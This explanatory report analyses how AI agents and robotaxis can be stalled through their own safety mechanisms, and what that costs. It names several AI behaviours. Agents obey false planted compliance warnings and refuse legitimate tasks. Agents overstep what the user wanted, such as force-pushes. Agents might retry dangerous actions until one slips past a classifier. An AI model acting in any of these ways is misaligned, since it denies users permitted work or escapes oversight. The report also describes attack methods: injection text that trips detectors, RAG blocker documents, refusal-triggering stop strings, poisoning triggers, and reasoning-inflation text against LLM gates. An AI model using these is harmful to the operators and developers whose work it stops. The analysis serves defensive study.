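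An intruder on a compromised server could keep an AI agent from examining the evidence by writing an obvious prompt injection into the logs. The detector would correctly flag the text as hostile, but it would also block a legitimate investigation. This would still count as a success in a test that scores the detector on whether it labels texts correctly.

Work stays blocked for as long as the agent has to read that text and it keeps triggering the gate. AgentDojo scores each task once, so it doesn't estimate how much time is lost.

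### False warnings

Planted text can also make the agent's own model stop, with no detector involved. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026), the attacker can write only to material that nobody has vouched for, such as the text of an outside document. Xiao planted a notice claiming that the item was on a compliance hold and that nobody should act on it. The notice's own text identified its source as unverified, and the official records showed no hold.

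Xiao tested three models on 51 tasks, with and without the false warning. Some runs also added an instruction to put caution first and stop at any sign of risk. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

| Model | Original instructions | Caution-first instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
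| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warning under either set of instructions, so an ordinary test would have missed the damage to it. In one run, a DeepSeek agent noticed that the document's record marked it as approved with no restrictions, but still followed the warning and asked the user to confirm clearance.

Each model ran each task once, and GPT-5.4 judged the completed work, including its own. These limits hardly matter for the Gemini result, since under the cautious instructions Gemini failed 41 tasks it had otherwise completed and completed none it had otherwise failed. They matter more for GPT-5.4, which also completed fewer tasks without any warning when told to be cautious (71%, down from 88%).

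Agents may also overlook a real restriction when the text describes it in neutral language. Xiao wrote two versions of the same litigation hold, one as a stern warning and one as plain facts about the case. DeepSeek stopped on all seven tasks with the stern version and on none with the factual one. In a second setting, where the agents published documents, DeepSeek showed no such difference, so wording may not be the only cause.

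To address this, Xiao made the agent check a warning before stopping. Xiao labeled each record with how far to trust its source and instructed the agent to look for confirmation in official records or in the document itself. DeepSeek and Gemini then completed all 15 document tasks with false warnings, compared with 27% and 13% under the cautious instructions. GPT-5.4's completion rate rose from 33% to 73% on these tasks, but only from 31% to 38% in the publishing setting.

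The check depends on records that the attacker can't change. When Xiao forged the trust labels on the 15 document tasks, the agents mostly carried on, because the official records still showed no hold. When Xiao changed those records, the agents stopped at least 93% of the time, as they should have. The experiment supplied the labels, and a company would need its own way to establish them.

An agent that learns to distrust warnings might also ignore a real one. Xiao tested this with genuinely confidential material on seven publishing tasks. Leaks fell from four to one for Gemini and from three to two for DeepSeek, but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4. Seven tasks are too few to determine the effect on confidentiality.

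### Blocker documents

Retrieval-augmented generation systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the best matches to a model. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that one planted document can stop such a system from answering a question the attacker chooses. A business owner might use this to keep bad reviews out of an automatic summary.

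The attacker must be able to add a document to the collection, edit it, ask the system questions and see its answers. The attacker also needs the victim's exact question, but doesn't need to know which model the system uses. The document begins with a copy of that question, which is enough for the search to select it more than 97% of the time. The rest of the document makes the model decline to answer.

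In the researchers' main method, a program finds this second part by trial and error. It starts with 50 meaningless tokens (the fragments of text that models read), tries 32 replacements at one position, and keeps whichever makes the system's answer most like a chosen refusal. The search took 160 rounds on average, or roughly 20 minutes for the smaller models on two graphics processors.

These documents blocked 28% to 73% of the questions that the system had previously answered, depending on the model and the setup. The models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The documents built for them blocked at most 13% of questions on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Documents built directly against GPT-4o blocked one out of ten questions.

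Only some of these failures involve a safety check. The researchers aimed for three kinds of refusal: too little information, harmful content and false information. But they counted any failure to answer as a successful attack, and the search could stop as soon as the reply contained "I don't know", the phrase the system's instructions told the model to use when it couldn't answer. The results therefore show that one document can stop the system from answering, but not how often a false safety alarm is the cause.

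Shafran and colleagues argue that safer models are easier to block from answering. Of three comparable models, Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy on one safety benchmark and was also the easiest to block. A model trained to decline doubtful requests could well be easier to push into declining, but three models are too few to establish the pattern.

The block should last as long as the document stays in the collection and the search keeps selecting it, though the researchers didn't measure this. It affects only the target question, since the search never selected a blocker for an unrelated one. Rewording the question also weakens the block. When GPT-4 Turbo rephrased the questions, the documents blocked 2% to 16% of them. Agents write their own search queries and may word them differently each time, so they are probably harder targets than a form with fixed questions.

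Even without an attack, rephrasing stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of the questions it had answered in their original form. In one case, rephrasing turned a question about the Hindu festival Holi into Hindi, and the system described Passover instead. Filtering out unnatural text works well against the meaningless tokens, but not against a plainly worded order to ignore the other documents, which some of the small models followed up to 90% of the time.

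How much training against prompt injection helped depended on the method. SecAlign cut the success rate of both kinds of document, those containing plain orders and those built by trial and error, to 20% or less. StruQ made two of the three models tested less likely to follow plain orders, but documents built by trial and error often worked better against StruQ-trained models than against undefended ones. SecAlign also left some agents unable to do ordinary work, so a company could use it to stop this attack and still lose the work it was trying to protect.

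### Reserved stop strings

The attacks described so far depend on fooling a model, and they sometimes fail. *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, by the security researcher Olejnik, describes a simpler method. According to Olejnik, Claude models always end the response with a refusal when the prompt contains a fixed string of characters. The check doesn't evaluate the content, so the string works anywhere in the prompt.

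An attacker only needs to put a string that triggers the safety filter into something the agent will read, such as a code comment, a page footer or a bug report. Suppose a company uses an agent to review source code for security problems, and the model decides which checks to run. If the code contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, but the program that controls the agent may still record the review as finished.

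Olejnik gives no test results, and the behavior may differ between models and products. If it works as described, resending the same text will produce the same refusal, so the item stays blocked until something removes the string or handles the item differently. The controlling program can detect the block by checking for the marked refusal that Anthropic documents.

If the company still uses code when its review is stopped, an attacker can add the string to malicious code to get it past the reviewer. If the company holds the code back, an attacker can delay other people's work by adding the string to shared files.

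A model could also learn a stop string during training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), researchers planted examples in a model's original training data so that a trigger string would make it produce gibberish. They suggest that publishers could put such a string on their pages to keep models from using the content. This denial-of-service attack doesn't involve a safety check, so nothing would mark the failure as a refusal.

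### Keeping the filter busy

An attacker can also stop an agent by preventing its gate from reaching a verdict. Many newer gates are language models that write an analysis before deciding. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that imitates the structure of that analysis and adds more categories and steps, which the gate works through as if they were part of its task.

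The attack made the analysis roughly 13 to 63 times as long on the eight models tested. Six earlier methods, which mostly try to distract the model with puzzles or odd strings, lengthened it by at most 20%. The planted text reads like a normal safety document, and a common injection detector rated the probability that it was an attack below 0.001.

Zhou and colleagues tested OpenHands, an open-source coding agent whose model rates the risk of each action it proposes. Planted text in a project's README file increased the number of tokens used for those ratings about 26-fold. They report that this raises the time spent on safety checks from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes per task. The longer time is almost exactly 26 times 138 seconds, so it looks like an estimate rather than a measurement. The average also appears to come from only three tasks. The planted text also led the agent to rate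 harmless actions as medium or high risk, though it had rated none of them high before.

The file stays in the project after the session ends, so it can slow down every later agent that reads it, including other developers' agents. Zhou and colleagues describe Claude Code's design as similar, but the same file might have less effect there because Claude Code's separate classifier doesn't receive file contents.

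A time limit on the check would cap the delay, but when time runs out, the gate must either let the action through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Zhou and colleagues tried both options with a 30-second limit, using a web agent on ten shopping tasks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, action allowed after time limit | 6 of 10 | 17 |
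| Attack, action blocked after time limit | 3 of 10 | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from the completion figures, but the timeouts show the trade-off. When the gate was set to block actions whose checks timed out, it stopped 34 of 55 actions. When it was set to allow them, the agent entered payment details and placed an order while ten checks timed out.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the agent continues or stops when a safety check times out. That is true if one rule covers every action, but a company can set different rules for different actions. It could let the agent keep searching for products after a timeout but not let it pay. The attacker could then delay the purchase, but couldn't get an unreviewed payment through.

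The paper also argues that stronger models are worse gates because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but its results don't clearly support this. On the shopping site, the planted text lengthened GPT-4o mini's output by a factor of 39, but the output of DeepSeek-R1, a dedicated reasoning model, by a factor of only 4.5.

When agents share a gate, a delay for one also delays the others. In a test where four agents shared a gate, a single poisoned item occupied it for more than 12 minutes, and the other agents waited about two minutes each. Total output fell by 23.3%, which is a serious loss but far short of the system-wide paralysis the paper claims.

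### How far the experiments reach

All of these measurements come from test systems. Zhang and colleagues worked on their own computers with public data, and Zhou and colleagues built the shopping site they attacked. Xiao states that the results don't establish a vulnerability in any deployed product. Olejnik explains how an attack could work but doesn't describe one that happened. Real software flaws like those in AnythingLLM show that attackers could get the access they need, but not that they have used it for such an attack.

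The two 2026 studies support the general idea for newer models and for agents that use tools. They don't replicate the original experiment, because neither tries to find a short text that triggers a content filter whatever the request. Zhang and colleagues' rates of 97% and above are therefore best read as results for a few small, open filters whose workings the attacker could inspect.

### What to do with a blocked item

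Olejnik recommends filtering untrusted text before it reaches the model, which is the obvious first step against a reserved string. An exact search for the string takes little compute and is almost never wrong. It can still miss a string that the agent assembles later, for example by decoding a file, so the filter has to check tool outputs as well as the original request.

Filtering is much harder when the hostile text is ordinary prose. A filter strict enough to catch text like Zhou and colleagues' will also remove useful instructions. The sanitizer in *Indirect Prompt Injections* raised GPT-4o's overall score under attack, but on the Slack tasks the score fell from 65.1% to 54.3%. Deleting text can also destroy evidence. An agent investigating a break-in needs to know that the intruder planted something in the logs, so the system should keep the original logs where a person can examine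 them.

A company can also isolate each item so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch. Suppose a batch contains 500 items, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the safety filter by accident. If any refusal stops the batch, about 39% of batches will fail (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). With isolation, the same filter accidentally blocks an average of only half an item per batch. Isolation helps even more against a deliberate attack, because without it one planted item would stop all 500 every time.

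Checking each item separately makes some harm harder to detect. A reviewer who looks at invoices one at a time may miss a fraud that shows only when two are compared, and an attacker can split a malicious instruction across several files. A company could run a second check on the combined results, but a hostile item that reaches that check could block the whole batch.

Another form of isolation is to pass the agent only the fields it needs. Xiao could not plant a warning in 12 of 63 tasks because the tools in those tasks didn't pass on the free text. This works for order numbers and prices but doesn't help an agent whose job is to read documents.

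Olejnik also recommends marking a stopped item "assessment incomplete". This is easy to do and prevents the worst mistake, counting a review that never happened as a pass. But downstream programs have to act on the label. A program that accepts anything not marked as dangerous will let incomplete items through. If it holds all incomplete items instead, attackers can create as many as they like and may overwhelm the people who have to clear them.

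Checking those items another way can clear some of them without a person. Switching to a different model often helps against text tuned to one target, as the 0.7% success rate on GPT-4o suggests. It helps less against false warnings, which stopped all three of the models Xiao tested on some tasks, or against text like Zhou and colleagues', which worked on every model they tried. A simple program that searches for known dangerous patterns won't get stuck in a long analysis, but it can't judge what unfamiliar code is for.

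Attackers can exploit the alternative route. If a strict reviewer's refusal sends an item to a lenient reviewer, an attacker can add a stop string to malicious code to get the lenient review. The company can prevent this by limiting what the lenient reviewer may approve. For example, it might let that reviewer extract text or sort files, but still require a full review of the code before anyone runs it.

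## The San Francisco blackout: robotaxis waiting for human confirmation

Handing a hard case to a person only helps if the person answers in time. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for human confirmation that the company's staff fell behind, and some cars sat in intersections waiting for a reply. The requests came from a cautious rule that all the cars were following, not from an attack. Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages.

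### What happened that day

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune reported, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a human remote assistance agent to confirm that it should cross. The car waits until someone answers, so this escalation fails closed.

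Other companies have made a different choice. Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Interiano was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day in a filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The city replied with its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The table combines the two.

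| Time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
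| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Most crossings went well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the backlog also affected people outside the taxis. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. A stalled robotaxi held up one transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

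Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. Waymo let riders finish their trips, and the cars then had to park or return to a depot. Some probably reached more dark traffic signals on the way and sent new confirmation requests. The company resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

### How many cars stalled

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition, which requires that the car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There were more stops than cars because some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

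In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, and Waymo later counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff and tow trucks. The company knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city's records list at least four such incidents.

These figures don't show how long the cars waited, since a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Its agents normally answer a car's request within seconds. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The number on duty the night of the blackout may have been different, and each agent can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for.

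Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Those requests cause little or no delay. At a dark signal, however, the car waited for the reply. The risk of a jam depends on how many requests hold up a car, so the total number of requests is a poor measure of it.

### Two diagnoses

Waymo blames its confirmation requests, which it introduced out of caution during its early deployment and hadn't updated as it grew. After the blackout, it began adapting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

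Both explanations can be true, but they require different fixes. If the rule was the main problem, Waymo can fix it by making cars request confirmation less often at dark signals. If Koopman is right, cars may need help with something else in the next emergency, and Waymo will fall behind on requests again unless it can detect an overload early and take cars off the road.

The city's records partly support Koopman. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted. A rule about dark signals probably doesn't explain that delay. During the blackout, nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the company wanted riders to reach their destinations and that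 the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. Those are fair reasons to finish trips in progress, but weaker reasons to keep accepting new ones.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He had seen companies in the industry manage requests poorly once demand exceeded their staff, and thought this could make delays keep growing beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a human agent answered the blocked car first, it still couldn't move until someone freed the car in front.

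Waymo has since changed its cars and operations. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The company also described a new system for prioritizing problems and better staffing for major incidents, but gave no staff numbers at the hearing.

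There is little evidence yet on whether these changes work. Waymo's filing came only six weeks after the blackout and doesn't give the number of requests before and after the change. In July 2026, Waymo cars again blocked San Francisco traffic for hours, this time because they ran out of battery power while idling in holiday gridlock (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). That incident doesn't show whether the new rule for dark signals works, but it does show that a different shared problem can still stop many cars at once.

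### A queue with ten reviewers

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. So the numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any team that reviews requests from agents.

Suppose ten reviewers each need one minute per request, so they can clear 600 an hour. Normal demand is 300 an hour, which leaves them idle half the time. Then 1,200 requests arrive in one hour. The reviewers clear 600 and leave 600 waiting. If they work in order of arrival, the last request to arrive waits an hour.

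The delay continues after the surge ends. 300 requests still arrive every hour, so the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 300 an hour and need two more hours to clear it. Over the three hours, 1,800 requests arrive and wait an average of 30 minutes.

An attacker can prevent the team from recovering by adding a steady 300 false alarms an hour, which raises demand to 600 an hour, the most the reviewers can handle. The table shows how long they would then need to clear a backlog of 600.

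| False alarms per hour | Spare capacity per hour | Time to clear 600 waiting requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 2 hours |
| 150 | 150 | 4 hours |
| 250 | 50 | 12 hours |
| 300 | 0 | Never |

The attack works even if the reviewers judge every false alarm correctly, because each one still takes a minute to review. At 300 false alarms an hour, the team could just about keep up on a quiet day, so the attack might go unnoticed until a real surge arrived. Even random variation in ordinary demand would create backlogs that the team had no spare time to clear.

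### Why the requests arrive together

If requests averaged 300 an hour and had unrelated causes, the hourly total would nearly always fall between 250 and 350 and would practically never reach 1,200. In a blackout, however, hundreds of cars with the same software reach dark signals within the same few hours and apply the same rule. The chance of a huge surge is then roughly the chance of a large blackout.

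A manager looking at the daily average would miss this risk and conclude that the team had plenty of spare time. A day with 23 normal hours and one hour of 1,200 requests averages 337.5 requests an hour, or 56% of what the ten reviewers can clear.

Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city, time of day, and expected trips and mileage to make sure it has enough staff. It can use those figures to predict a busy Friday evening, but not a substation fire. The company also expects requests per mile to keep falling and plans to adjust staffing to match. If it staffs for average demand, a later blackout could affect a larger fleet with fewer human agents per car.

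A surge in help requests can also lead to more requests. A stalled car may block other robotaxis, which then stop and request help too. A car that gets permission to cross may reach another dark signal a few blocks later and rejoin the queue.

Software agents can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of an agent and sends all their escalations to one review team. If an updated classifier starts flagging a common command, every copy that uses that command will start asking for approval on the same morning. The team would have seen no warning in the previous month's figures.

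### Traffic cones

In the summer of 2023, members of the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The driverless cars, run by Waymo and its then competitor Cruise, did not move until someone removed the cones. The group was protesting the expansion of commercial robotaxi service, which state regulators approved that August.

The activists caused a denial of service by triggering the cars' safety checks. It is reasonable for a car to stop when there is an unexplained object on its hood, so a more accurate check would not have solved the problem. More remote staff would not have solved it either, because someone has to go to the car to remove the cone. If each visit takes 30 minutes, ten field crews can free 20 cars an hour, and activists who place more than 20 cones an hour will outpace them unless passersby help.

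The protest needed a person at every car, which limited how far it could spread. Attackers who target software agents may not have that limit, because text planted in one shared file can make many agents ask for help at once.

### Comparing the remedies

The next table applies four remedies to the earlier surge of 1,200 requests in one hour, assuming that 5% of the requests are urgent and 900 contain the same question.

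| Remedy | Longest wait | When the backlog is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 2 hours after the surge |
| Ten extra reviewers, starting after 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes after the surge |
| Urgent requests first | About 1 minute if urgent, just over 60 if not | 2 hours after the surge |
| A default action after 5 minutes without an answer | 5 minutes | 10 minutes after the surge |
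| One decision for the 900 identical requests, made after 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes after the surge begins |

Twenty permanent reviewers could handle the surge with no backlog, but they would be idle three quarters of the time in a normal hour. On-call staff cost less and still help a lot if they can start quickly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

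A company can also reduce demand on its remote staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if needed, will call in more people, move work to another center or cut the number of available robotaxis. Limiting the number of cars or software agents in use is the surest way to keep demand within what the staff can handle, but it works slowly once those cars or agents are in the middle of a job.

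Ranking confirmation requests by danger doesn't shorten the queue, but it could have helped the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. It's hard to know which requests are urgent, because a car may detect only a dark signal when the city knows that a fire crew is on its way to that street. San Francisco already sends companies messages about areas to avoid. At the hearing, city departments recommended connecting those messages to Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to it. Ranking also gives attackers a reason to make false alarms look urgent, so it should rely on information they can't easily forge.

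Waymo says a car that loses contact with remote assistance can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. During the blackout, the connection apparently still worked but answers came late, so cars kept waiting. A timeout rule would treat a late answer like a lost connection and have the car fall back on a safe default. At a dark signal, the car could pull over or cross as it would at a four-way stop.

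Stopping is not always safe. According to Smith, a car that just pauses in an active traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state by itself. A software agent's default can depend on the action, as in the earlier shopping agent example.

The default has to be good because it will apply in many cases. With the five-minute limit in the table, about 550 of the 1,200 requests would time out before a reviewer reached them. An attacker who can fill the queue can also trigger the default when they choose. Developers should therefore test the default as carefully as the agent's normal behavior, including on cases an attacker would pick.

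By marking a region as blacked out, staff can answer the same question once for all the cars there. In the example, answering the 900 identical requests separately would take 15 hours of reviewers' time. This approach suits the December blackout best because it removes most of the surge in requests without using more cars or staff.

Markey's office describes a case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended. The same mistake in an instruction to the whole fleet could affect hundreds of cars. Requests that look identical may also need different answers. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. Waymo later recalled its robotaxis over problems with manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is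 Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

A shared decision should therefore cover a limited area, expire after a set time and leave each agent free to stop if it sees something unforeseen. It also works only after someone has recognized that the requests have a common cause, so the agents still need a safe default until then.

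## Permission requests in coding agents

A coding agent usually asks the developer who started it for approval. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent waits for the developer's answer before taking an action that the developer's rules don't already allow or block. According to Anthropic, this covers most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

Such requests can come often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, or about one in 14. If a developer starts such a session and goes to lunch, it may stop almost at once and wait for them to return. Developers who stay may develop approval fatigue, paying less attention to each request as they approve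 more of them.

### Approving without reading

Users accept 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates could mean that users approve requests without reading them, or that they review carefully and nearly every request is safe. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but they may have reasons other than safety.

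In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers' own files weren't at risk, so developers may be more careful at work. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing wasn't random, part of the decline may come from quick approvers reaching their fiftieth request sooner. Still, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

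Many users also switch the requests off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. An agent that requests permission too often can therefore have fewer of its actions checked than one that seldom does.

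### A classifier in place of most requests

Auto mode sends most of these requests to the classifier described earlier instead of to the user. Most file edits inside the project skip the classifier because the user can review them later. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before making a final decision.

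The engineering post reports how often each version made mistakes.

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

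The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false positives but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

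Some false positives are likely because the classifier receives so little information. It gets neither tool outputs nor the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier can't distinguish that number from one the agent made up, so it may block a correct cancellation. When Anthropic also hid the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

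The 0.4% rate may not match what users experience now. It comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the company has since changed the classifier's model and extended the list of blocked actions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment, but it gave no new rate for harmless actions.

The company cited one customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a denial, as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't show this, because mistaken blocks alone could explain all of Gusto's denials. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, if errors are independent.

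### Limits on repeated denials

A blocked agent can usually find another way, so a false positive tends to add only one retry. Without a limit on retries, however, an agent could keep trying versions of a dangerous action until one got through. If each version had an independent 17% chance of passing the classifier, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten.

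Claude Code limits such attempts by stopping auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of blocks in a row, so the session total is needed to catch an agent that alternates blocked commands with harmless ones. If the user is present, they can restart auto mode by approving the permission request that follows.

At the time of Anthropic's engineering post, an unattended run ended when it reached the limit. Anthropic now lets such a run continue, which saves the remaining legitimate work but also lets an unattended agent keep making dangerous attempts.

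Independent errors would almost never reach the limit. At an error rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block three particular actions in a row about once in 16 million times, and it would make twenty wrong blocks in about 5,000 reviewed actions. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always share a cause. Anthropic says the classifier is usually missing context about the user's infrastructure. By default, it blocks pushes to a company's own source-control organization until someone lists that organization as trusted, so an agent told to push code there may fail however it writes the command.

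Anyone who can deliberately cause denials can also use the limit to stop the agent. Planted text could steer it toward an action that the classifier reliably blocks. Someone who can edit the project might not need to deceive the agent, because they could make the only setup step a script that downloads and runs code, which the classifier blocks by default. Three such blocks would have ended an unattended run under the original rule, and they still pause an interactive session until the user answers.

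This is an inference from the published rules, not a reported attack. A higher limit would make the agent harder to stop this way, but would also give a dangerous agent more attempts.

### When the agent asks and when people interrupt

The model can also stop to ask a question when no rule requires it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied these pauses in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but less often than Claude stopped to ask.

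Experienced users approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% at around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

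Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but these users may also give the agent harder tasks, and people who disliked working this way may have stopped using it.

Most of the pauses weren't safety checks. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to get approval before acting in only 11%. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

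These data can't show whether the pauses were necessary. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To judge a pause, a researcher would need to know what the agent would have done without an answer and whether the result would have been acceptable. If users nearly always chose the option the agent already favored, many questions may have been unnecessary.

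Interruptions are just as hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean that the agent was doing well or that nobody was watching. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people can intervene less without making the results worse, although the agent and the way people used it may both have changed in that time.

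### Codex asks at a boundary

Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach. By default, these commands have no network access and can typically touch only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. The user answers these requests by default but can have a separate reviewer agent handle most of them, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

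| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What gets reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Actions that would cross the sandbox boundary |
| Does the reviewer see tool outputs? | No | Yes, the relevant ones |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Asks the user, or continues without the blocked action if nobody can answer | Ends the current turn |

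In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Codex's reviewer can see tool outputs, so it could check where a job number came from, but text planted in those outputs could also reach the reviewer.

In long sessions, occasional wrong denials drop out of Codex's 50-review window, whereas Claude Code keeps counting them until the session reaches twenty denials. But Codex ends the turn when it reaches its limit, so someone who can cause three denials in a row can still stop the work. Codex treats reviewer timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

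Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved themselves. The remaining 0.9% is a false-positive rate only if users were right to approve those requests, and tired users approve bad ones too. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. These figures can't be used to rank Codex against Claude Code, because the companies used different test cases and review different sets of actions.

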